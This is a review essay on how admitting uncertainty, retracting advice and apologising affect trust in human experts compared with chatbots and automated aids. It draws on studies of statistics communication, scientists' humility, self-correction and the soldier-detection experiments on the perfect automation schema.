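# Does Admitting Uncertainty and Error Help Machines as It Helps Human Experts?

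## The question, and how trust in an advisor is measured

Psychologists have long studied how people react when a human expert admits to being unsure or takes back advice. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied the same question for machines, first with automated detection aids, then with forecasting algorithms, and now with chatbots. Chatbots make mistakes, and developers can train them to be more or less open about it. If openness drives users away, developers have a reason to make chatbots sound more confident than they should.

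A doctor looks at a patient's rash and says, "I'm not sure, but I think it's an allergy." Two days later the doctor calls her and says, "I was wrong earlier. It's an infection." The first message contains a hedge, a statement of uncertainty attached to an answer. The second is a retraction, the withdrawal or correction of something the advisor said before. Would the patient think better or worse of the doctor after these messages, and would her opinion of a chatbot change in the same way if she had described the rash to it and received identical messages?

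### Two readings of an admission

Either message may lead the patient to conclude that the advisor is honest, since an advisor who only wanted to impress her would have kept quiet. It may also lead her to conclude that the advisor is less able than she had thought, since a better one would have recognised the infection at once. The first conclusion raises her trust and the second lowers it, so the net effect depends on how much weight she gives to each.

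Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, examined a trade-off of this kind in apologies. An apology confirms the fault, which should lower trust, but it also expresses regret and so signals an intention to do better, which should raise trust. They argued that the balance depends on whether the fault is one of competence or integrity. People know that able people sometimes perform badly, so they infer little about ability from one poor performance. But they commonly believe that honest people never embezzle, so they treat a single theft as strong evidence of dishonesty. Admitting a lapse of competence should therefore lower trust only slightly, far less than admitting dishonesty would.

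They tested this on 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had once filed a return understating a client's income, either on purpose or because she did not know the tax code. The applicant then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. Apologising generally worked better than denial when she was accused of a mistake, and worse when she was accused of a deliberate act. This pattern appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or on a general scale of willingness to take a risk on her. The students' ratings of her integrity accounted for the effect on hiring.

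The point about bad days might not apply to a machine. A doctor can miss something because she is tired, but software does not get tired, so a listener may take its wrong answer as the limit of what it can do. Listeners may also give a chatbot less credit for honesty, because the doctor spoke up despite having a reputation to protect, whereas a company trained the chatbot to produce its sentence. But developers can repair software, so a retraction might suggest that a repair is coming. These are only reasons to expect a difference, and they do not all favor the doctor.

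Whether people credit software with honesty at all is partly a philosophical question. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe a school of philosophers who think trust in AI is a confusion. On this view, a person can rely on a chair or a computer, but can only trust something that has motives such as good will. Ordinary speakers seem less strict. In one study Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

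### Two theories with opposite predictions

If people treat chatbots as they treat other people, the doctor and the chatbot should fare alike. The theory known as "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, predicts this. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". In the best-known experiment, a 1994 study of politeness, a computer taught participants some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who rated it on an identical machine in another room. The proposed evolutionary explanation was that the brain responds to social cues regardless of their source because, for most of human history,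 only living creatures, and mostly other humans, behaved socially.

That experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference, 5.7 in both groups. She suggests that the effect holds only for technology that is still new to its users, though she allows that people today may assume all computers share data and so be polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but still expects the theory to apply to chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, a poor stand-in for a chatbot that someone consults every day.

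People who apply social rules to machines do not always apply the same rules they apply to humans. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked participants how socially appropriate various decisions were in games about splitting resources. Participants held machines to different norms from humans when the machine proposed the split, but they judged a machine's rejection of someone else's offer no less appropriate than a person's.

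The rival account is the expectation-violation view. People presume that a machine is accurate, so an error violates an expectation they didn't have of the doctor. Two related ideas are the perfect automation schema, a proposed belief that machines perform almost perfectly, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. In their review, Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system falls quickly once people see it perform incorrectly, especially on tasks they consider easy. On this view, "I was wrong earlier" should reduce trust in the chatbot more than in the doctor, because the listener didn't expect the chatbot to make an error.

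Deciding between the two theories requires comparing a human and a machine that make the same admission after the same error. If an experiment includes only a chatbot, and trust in it drops after a retraction, the result fits both theories, because a doctor might have lost just as much trust.

### How people explain a failure

The effect of an admission also depends on what the listener thinks caused the error or uncertainty. In attribution theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such explanations, Weiner's *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985) sorts causes by whether they are internal or external to the person, stable or changeable, and controllable or uncontrollable. If a pupil fails mathematics for lack of aptitude, the cause is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Lack of effort is also internal, but the pupil can change it. Bad luck is external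 and changeable.

What people expect next depends most on whether they think the cause is stable. Earlier theorists had noticed that people raise their expectations after succeeding at a game of skill but often don't after winning a game of chance, and they attributed this to skill being an internal cause and luck an external one. Weiner objected that skill and luck also differ in stability, and argued from many experiments that stability explains the difference in expectations. People who attribute a failure to a lasting cause expect it to happen again. For example, customers who blame a faulty product on a bad company want a refund, while those who blame a bad shipment are content with an exchange. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner calls these findings "definitively replicable".

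The causes of a doctor's errors are fairly easy to sort. "The laboratory mixed up your sample" gives an external cause that will probably not recur, while "I have never learned to recognise this disease" gives an internal one that may well persist. The causes of a chatbot's errors are harder to sort. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) grouped users' reactions to chatbot errors that came with an apology. For a factual error, about 12% blamed the user's own input and 11% blamed missing or outdated knowledge, while 10% expressed a belief that AI can improve. For a biased answer, 12% blamed the programming and 9% the training data. When the chatbot had made something up, 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes and 18% reported losing trust.

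People could disagree about whether training data are inside or outside a chatbot, and about whether a programming fault is stable, given that an engineer could remove it. Weiner stressed that people classify the same cause differently, and noted that even ability looks changeable to someone who thinks it can be learned. Attribution theory could therefore support either prediction. Listeners who think software is fixed should expect the error again, while those who think it learns should be more forgiving.

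### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's stated belief that an advisor is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether they follow it, move toward it or ignore it. The distinction goes back at least to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

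Everett and colleagues point out that many trust questionnaires mix items about performance with items about morality. One widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". If a retraction made a chatbot seem more honest but less able, the two changes could cancel out in the total score, and the experimenter would report no effect.

For reliance the common measure is the weight of advice. It comes from what psychologists call the judge-advisor set-up, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes: a participant estimates some quantity, receives an estimate from another person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final answer. The formula is

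weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 70 kg. The advisor says 80 kg, and the participant settles on 75 kg. The weight of advice is (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 70 and 1 if she had moved to 80. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

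In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, so an average below 0.5 is ordinary and is not by itself a sign of distrust. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several experiments and found that the weights fell into three clusters, because some people chose either their own estimate or the advice, while others averaged the two. Averages can therefore mislead. Ten people who each move halfway produce a mean of 0.5, and so do five who adopt the advice outright and five who ignore it. A hedge might lead a few people who would have adopted the advice to ignore it, without changing how anyone else responds.

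How much people trust an advisor often differs from how much they rely on it. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust an automated system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

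In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Over the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. When nobody told the students which answers were correct, 90% switched to the chatbot's answer after four rounds of good advice, and 89% did so after four rounds of bad advice. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the advisor was wrong, students gave the always-right chatbot 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. These ratings suggest that the students partly noticed the errors, even though their switching showed no sign of it.

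Each student felt least sure about the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance, so those percentages are inflated. A later experiment in the series used answers that students had got right with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still talked 48% of them out of the correct answer, compared with 38% for the always-right one, a difference that could be due to chance. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, the figures were 21% for the always-wrong chatbot and 67% for the always-right one. People outside a laboratory seldom get such prompt correction, so an advisor's own admissions could matter. Jones and colleagues mention older research in which people told good human advisors from bad ones without any feedback, possibly because an advisor who gave a very wide range of estimates revealed a lack of confidence.

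Admissions have to be accurate to be useful in this way. Calibration is the match between an advisor's stated confidence and how often the advisor is right. Someone who claims to be 70% sure on a hundred occasions should be right on about seventy. Lee and See also call a listener's trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but their other term for this, appropriate trust, avoids confusion. They describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Everett and colleagues likewise warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better.

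A made-up case shows how an admission can lower trust and still help. Of 100 questions, a chatbot answers 80 plainly and gets 90% of those right. It hedges on the other 20 and gets half of them right. A user who follows every answer ends up with 82 correct. A user who looks up the 20 hedged answers in a reliable source ends up with 92, although she has relied on the chatbot less and may well rate it lower. If the 20 hedges had been placed at random, looking them up would have gained her fewer than four correct answers on average, instead of ten.

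## What happens when human experts admit doubt or error

If a doctor gains little trust by telling her patient "I was wrong earlier," a chatbot that gains none from the same admission is at little disadvantage. Experiments do show gains for human experts, but the gains depend heavily on what the admission is compared with. A researcher who voices doubts about an old study may look better than one who insists the study was right, yet no better than one who never mentions it. Experimenters therefore have to compare admission with silence to find out whether the admission itself earned any trust.

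Results also depend on which part of trust the experimenter measures. Many of the studies on scientists use a questionnaire that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. People rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives. Six pairs measure expertise (such as competent–incompetent), four measure integrity (such as honest–dishonest), and four measure benevolence, or good intentions toward others (such as considerate–inconsiderate).

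### Uncertain facts

Scientists and officials often fear that people will trust them less if they mention uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

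Trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the bare figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the people who wrote the report varied much less, at 4.55 for the bare figure, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal statement.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Stating the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and stating it in words lowered it by 0.55. Stating it in words lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while a range lowered it by about 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.21 drop came mostly from the first experiment, since in the other three no way of stating uncertainty significantly lowered trust in the source compared with a bare figure.

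Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they learn that it is. But their participants were not very sensitive to how uncertain it was. In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, and the width did not significantly change how uncertain they thought the figure was. Trust was slightly higher with the narrow range than with the original, but doubling the width had no effect on trust. Participants may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment.

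Readers also missed the slightest hedges. When a news text said that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000", they found the figure no less certain than when "estimated" was left out. An expert who hedges this lightly keeps the audience's trust only because the audience doesn't notice the hedge.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, a subject that divides the British public. Only the explicit verbal statement lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28. People hostile to immigration and people who favoured it reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a trial on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article on the labour market. Those who saw a range around the unemployment rate noticed the uncertainty, but did not trust the number or the statisticians any less. These readers had chosen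 to answer a survey about official statistics, and already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7.

In a much larger follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reached the same main conclusion. They gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have made the statistics seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

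An average near zero can hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on how people respond when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. In those studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

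The sources in those experiments were faceless officials. An advisor who speaks for herself can express uncertainty about the event or about her own knowledge, and listeners treat the two differently. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not think less of advisors who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was "more likely" than another.

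Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary for general readers, reports that when participants chose directly between two advisors, most were inclined to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty. But it also reports that participants disliked it when an advisor who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

This may be because "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "there is a 70% chance" describes the world. A listener can hear the first as ignorance, but giving the second takes some knowledge. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly suggest that the precision of a range makes people less inclined to read it as a sign of incompetence. Neither explanation quite accounts for "probably", which also describes the event and is no vaguer than "more likely".

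When advisors express uncertainty, people seem to rely on their advice more, as well as rate them more highly. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an advisor's, which came with or without a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value). In all but one of their studies, participants favored the advisor's forecast more often when it came with the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

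These were forecasts, and nobody expects an advisor to know the future. A doctor who is unsure about a rash is in a weaker position, because the rash already has a cause and the patient may suspect that a better doctor would recognise it. Psychologists writing in Scientific American report that many people assume a true expert "knows all". Some theorists think people expect something similar of machines, so the doctor's advantage over a chatbot when admitting doubt may be smaller than the expectation-violation view implies.

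All of this concerns how people react before they learn whether the advice was right. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied how people judge witnesses in legal cases after learning of an error. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. But an error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about the mistaken detail than to one who had been hesitant about it, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge whether a witness's confidence matches her knowledge. A doctor who hedges when she is more likely to be wrong might therefore lose a little credibility at first and regain it when her patients find out which diagnoses were wrong.

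### Scientists who seem humble

Intellectual humility is awareness that one's beliefs may be mistaken or incomplete. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of it with 2,034 participants. In the first, 298 people rated scientists in general, and those who considered scientists humbler tended to trust them more. The correlation was strong, at 0.62, but people who like scientists may rate them well on everything.

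In the second study, 317 people read an article about Susan Moore, an invented scientist working on treatments for long COVID. One version quoted a colleague who said Moore was not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something. In another, the colleague said Moore was not afraid to assert what she knew. A neutral version left out such remarks. The third study repeated this with 369 people and an invented psychologist who recommended talking to people with opposing political views.

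| Average rating | Humble | Neutral | Not humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the long COVID scientist | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Trust in the psychologist | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Belief in the long COVID research | 4.85 | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| Belief in the psychologist's research | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.17 |

The humble scientists clearly did better than the arrogant ones. Compared with the neutral description, humility reliably raised trust only for the psychologist. The gain for the long COVID scientist could have been due to chance (p = 0.078). Humility did not make people believe the research more than the neutral article did in either study. Much of the difference between humble and arrogant scientists was therefore a penalty for arrogance. The effects on perceived integrity and benevolence were larger than the effect on perceived expertise.

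The fourth study used an invented climate scientist and recorded what its 371 participants did. When the scientist seemed humble, 36% asked for information about switching to the plant-rich diet she recommended, compared with 21% when she did not seem humble. Koetke and colleagues had dropped the neutral version to make the comparison more sensitive, so the difference may have arisen because humility attracted people or because arrogance put them off.

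In all of these experiments, humility was mostly described, for instance through a colleague's praise for someone's openness, rather than shown through an admission. The fifth study came closer to testing an admission. Koetke and colleagues asked specialists how scientists should express humility, and turned the most common suggestions into three versions of an interview with a scientist about taking breaks from social media. In one, the scientist showed personal humility, for instance by updating her beliefs and sharing credit. In the other two, she discussed the limits of either her methods or her results. Each of 679 people, chosen to match the US census, read one of these versions or a neutral interview used for comparison.

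None of the three approaches raised trust significantly. Average trust ranged from 6.05 after the neutral interview to 6.28 when the scientist described the limits of her results, and the scale stopped at 7, so there was little room to improve. Two of the approaches made people believe the research less. Belief averaged 5.39 after the neutral interview, 5.02 when she described the limits of her methods and 4.89 when she described the limits of her results, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Expressing personal humility left belief almost unchanged at 5.32 and made her seem clearly humbler, which describing the limits of her methods did not.

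Koetke and colleagues call the drop in belief a backfire. That seems too harsh, because a reader who learns that a finding may not apply widely should believe it a little less. The same pattern appeared with the unemployment figures, where people lost more trust in the claim than in the person behind it.

### Disclosing a flaw

An expert who has actually made a mistake has more to lose. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme tested this case in *Disclose your flaws!* (2016). Bromme describes the experiment's design and results in a lecture, *Fraudulent results and failed replications*. They gave 91 students, aged 19 on average, a scientist's blog post about a drug meant to improve mental performance. Some students also saw a comment, written by either the blogger himself or another expert, that criticised the post for making the results sound more conclusive than they were. The rest saw no comment.

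The students rated the blogger higher on integrity when he criticised himself than when the other expert did (r = 0.47, where 0.5 conventionally counts as a large effect). They also rated him higher on benevolence (r = 0.33), but no higher on expertise. According to the summary in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), a blogger who admitted error was seen as less expert than one who made no admission, but as having more integrity and benevolence. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

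A companion experiment with 101 students replaced the scientific criticism with ethical arguments for and against such drugs. On a scale from 1 to 7, the blogger's average integrity rating was about the same when he raised the arguments himself (4.69) as when nobody did (4.66), but lower when another expert raised them (3.92).

Altenmüller and colleagues examined the case of researchers who doubt their own earlier work. In their first study, 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said, unprompted, either that he now doubted an old study of his because it had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had no weaknesses. He then said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms being discussed in psychology, such as publishing his data.

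Doubting his own study slightly raised Romberg's combined score for integrity and benevolence. Among readers who heard him reject the reforms, for example, it rose from 3.44 to 3.83 out of 6. His expertise score did not change significantly, and neither did people's readiness to believe his future findings. Promising reform raised the integrity and benevolence score far more. When he had criticised his old study, the score was 3.83 if he rejected the reforms and 5.06 if he promised to adopt many of them. Promising to adopt only some of them worked about as well.

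Altenmüller and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this study's comparison. The researcher who did not criticise himself explicitly declared his study free of weaknesses, which may have put readers off. Their second study therefore added a version in which the researcher described his results without expressing doubt or certainty. The 288 people in this part gave these average ratings, again out of 6:

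| | Denied any doubt | Said nothing | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

None of the differences between the researcher who expressed doubt and the one who said nothing was statistically significant. The one who denied any doubt did worse than both on every measure. The phrase "No harm" in the paper's title describes these results more accurately than the increase in trustworthiness claimed in its subtitle.

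The evidence for promising reform was stronger. In a separate interview, which 322 people rated, a researcher who promised reforms scored 4.98 for integrity and benevolence, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused. He also scored higher for expertise, at 5.22 compared with 4.86 for the undecided researcher. But this part of the study didn't include a researcher who said nothing about reforms, so some of the gain may reflect a dislike of indecision.

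Altenmüller and colleagues point to the wording to explain why the blogger was seen as less expert after his admission and Romberg was not. Romberg saw the weaknesses in his study in the light of his current knowledge of methods, so he had evidently learned something since. In terms of attribution theory, the cause of his error no longer applied. The blogger had only corrected a careless overstatement, which he might make again.

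The first study excluded 184 of its 521 participants, 105 of them because they had misunderstood whether Romberg criticised himself or wanted reforms. In the second, most participants were students and four-fifths were women. The results therefore describe attentive and mostly well-educated readers, and an admission may have less effect on readers who barely notice it.

An admission may also affect one scientist differently from a whole field. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research in which scientists who shared a failure seemed warmer and more open, and this increased support for science. But Wingen found that public trust in psychology can fall when people hear about its replication crisis, the discovery that many published results fail when other researchers repeat the studies. Wingen also found that this trust is hard to restore.

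### Apologies and blame

The flaws in those studies were honest mistakes. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the tax accountant found that apologies work better for mistakes than for deliberate wrongdoing. They had set out to explain a contradiction in older research. In one earlier study, a politician accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes in a simulated debate by denying it than by apologising. In another, a senator accused of taking a bribe kept a better reputation by denying responsibility. But in research on cooperation games, apologising for an opportunistic move could restore cooperation better than denying it. Kim and colleagues explained the contradiction by distinguishing faults of competence from faults of integrity.

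In their second experiment, evidence of guilt or innocence emerged after the accused person had responded. Trust recovered better after an apology if the evidence showed guilt, and better after a denial if it showed innocence. Denying the charge is therefore risky for a guilty person, because evidence may emerge later. It may be less risky for organisations. Fuoli et al. found that denial repaired trust in an organisation better than apology did, even when there was strong evidence of its guilt.

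Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame Is Better Than Less*, compared apologies that took full responsibility with apologies that put part of the blame on circumstances. Taking full responsibility repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while shifting some of the blame worked better after a failure of integrity. The first result is a little surprising, since "I misread the test" seems to reveal more about a doctor's ability than "the laboratory sent me a bad sample". Perhaps people expect someone who accepts the blame to fix the problem, but think someone who blames the laboratory has no reason to change.

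The two kinds of fault can also occur in one event. A doctor who misdiagnoses a rash and promptly tells her patient has made only an error of competence. If she discovers the error and says nothing for a month, a patient who finds out will also question her honesty, and an apology will then help the doctor less.

### When admission helps a person

Admitting doubt or error helps human experts most when the alternative is worse than silence. The blogger did better when he criticised himself than when another expert did it, and the researcher who voiced doubts did better than the one who claimed to have none. An expert whose mistake would otherwise never come to light has much less to gain, at least in reputation.

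The fault should also be one of competence, and the expert should give people a reason to expect better next time. In the research on self-correction, a promise to change helped the speaker more than the criticism of past work did. When a question is still open, giving a range or a probability is safer than saying "I'm not sure", although the evidence for this comes mainly from statistics and forecasts.

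Even then, the admission mainly makes the expert seem more honest. It usually leaves her reputation for expertise unchanged or slightly lower, and people may believe the particular claim less. A doctor who wants her patient to finish a course of antibiotics could therefore make that less likely by listing every weakness in the evidence, even if the patient thinks more highly of her for it.

These findings suggest that the doctor treating the patient with the rash could improve both of her messages. Instead of "I'm not sure, but I think it's an allergy", she might say that there is about a 70% chance of an allergy and that an infection is the main alternative. Two days later, after saying "I was wrong earlier", she could explain that she had misread an early sign of infection and now orders a swab in such cases. No experiment here tested this exact pair of messages, but each change follows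 a pattern that worked better for human advisors.

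## The soldier-detection experiments and the expectation of perfect machines

The idea that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's comes in large part from experiments with photographs of camouflaged soldiers. The psychologist Mary Dzindolet ran them around 2000 with colleagues at Cameron University in Oklahoma and the US Army Research Laboratory. The military was using more automated aids, but people often ignored good ones and followed bad ones. In interviews, some soldiers who had served in the Gulf War said they had turned their automated systems off.

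### Finding the soldier

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post. About half of the photographs showed a soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. Each photograph stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second, and the student then said whether it had shown a soldier.

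Some students had help from a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The experimenters told other students that they would see the previous participant's answers instead.

Before starting, students estimated how many errors their aid would make in 200 photographs. They expected about 14 errors from the contrast detector (93% accuracy) and about 46 from the previous participant (77% accuracy). Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The experimenters had told everyone that their aid was not perfect.

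Students then used the contrast detector differently depending on when they saw its answer. In one experiment, they saw it before giving their own. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as evidence that people relied on the detector too much. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's answer instead of looking carefully oneself.

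The comparison doesn't quite show excessive reliance, because anyone who gives an aid any weight, even a sensible amount, will do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. A better sign of excessive reliance is that students relied on the 60% detector about as much as others relied on the 90% detector.

In other experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the detector's answer. After the last photograph, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Of those told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, the aid had made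 half as many errors as the student, and 67% of students still ignored it.

The choice cost them little, since a student who was right 80% of the time would expect to earn $4.00 from ten trials, compared with $4.50 from an aid that was right 90% of the time. The students' written reasons also suggest that many weren't judging the aid. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt they ought to be paid for their own work, which one called more "fair". When the aid had made about as many errors as the student, 71% pointed out that switching would earn them nothing extra.

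### From a gap to a schema

People may prefer their own answers to anyone else's, so Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) compared automated aids with human ones in three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students generally preferred to rely on themselves. They said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one.

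Dzindolet and colleagues explained this gap between words and behaviour by assuming that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines will perform perfectly. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, a more recent paper on teamwork with machines, holds that such high expectations make people pay too much attention to a machine's errors.

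Suppose both aids make the same number of errors, 20 in 200 photographs. Students expected 14 errors from the contrast detector and 46 from the previous participant, so the detector has done worse than expected and the participant much better. A student could easily be disappointed by the machine and impressed by the person.

But disappointment alone would not make her prefer the person. If she averaged what she had expected with what she saw, she would put the detector at 17 errors and the person at 33, and would still choose the detector. To prefer the person, she has to give the machine's errors more weight than the person's. The schema therefore requires people both to expect a lot of machines beforehand and to judge them harshly afterwards. The estimates of 14 and 46 errors are direct evidence for the high expectations, but Dzindolet and colleagues inferred the harsh judgment from what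 students did.

The students' sense of fairness does not explain the gap. Those with a human aid were more likely to say they felt obliged to rely on themselves (44%, compared with 17% of those with the contrast detector), which should have made them neglect the human aid more. The students had also expected the machine to do better than the human, which counts against the explanation that they trusted machines less from the start. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) later found that people do trust machines less from the start.

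*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust from moment to moment and found that it fell more after an automated aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded. This would happen even if people were just keeping an accurate count. If an aid has been right on 18 of 20 photographs, its success rate is 90%. One more correct answer raises the rate to 90.5%, but one more error lowers it to 85.7%, a change nine times as large. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor with a good record, so the larger drop in trust after an error does not by itself support the schema.

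The same paper found weaker evidence that people lose more trust in an aid when it fails on an item they got right. In the soldier task, a student who clearly saw a soldier would know that the detector's "absent" was wrong. If she had missed the soldier, she might not realise that "present" was right. Without feedback, she would notice the detector's mistakes on easy photographs but miss some of its successes on hard ones. She could misjudge a human aid in the same way.

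People may also decide how far to use a machine without much regard for its errors. Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. One of its three subsystems failed from time to time, and participants could switch each subsystem between manual and automatic control. They rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. Their reliance on automation depended on how they rated its ability compared with their own. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes a later experiment in which players of an online game disagreed with an AI's advice in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. They can't have been neglecting the AI mainly to punish its mistakes.

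### Explaining in advance why the aid might err

If a machine's errors do damage because people don't expect them, a warning might reduce the damage. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), in the last of three studies using the soldier photographs. Students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

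In this early test of a machine that users knew was fallible, students who were given an explanation for its mistakes thought better of it than students who saw mistakes without one. On the simplest version of the expectation-violation view, hearing that a machine makes mistakes should instead lower people's opinion of it.

Attribution theory offers one explanation. An error could mean that something is wrong with the whole system, unless the user can trace it to a limited cause. Suppose a student knows that a routine looking for contrasts can mistake a tree's shadow for a person. When the routine displays "present" for an empty patch of woodland, she can blame the shadow and go on trusting the routine in open country. She is also less surprised because she expected such errors.

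Admitting imperfection alone may not be enough. In the earlier experiments, students had heard that the aid was not perfect and still expected it to be right 93% of the time. This comparison is between different experiments, but it suggests that explaining why the aid can err matters more than admitting that it can. The explanation also tells people something about how the aid works, which could make it seem better designed. Separating these effects would require another group that learned how the aid worked without hearing that it could fail.

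However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. Suppose a student working alone would judge 150 of the 200 photographs correctly. If she always followed the detector, she would get 180 right with one that was 90% accurate and 120 with one that was 60% accurate. An explanation that persuaded her to do so would therefore give her 30 more correct answers in the first case and 30 fewer in the second. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid can become worse than none when its reliability falls below roughly 70% to 75%.

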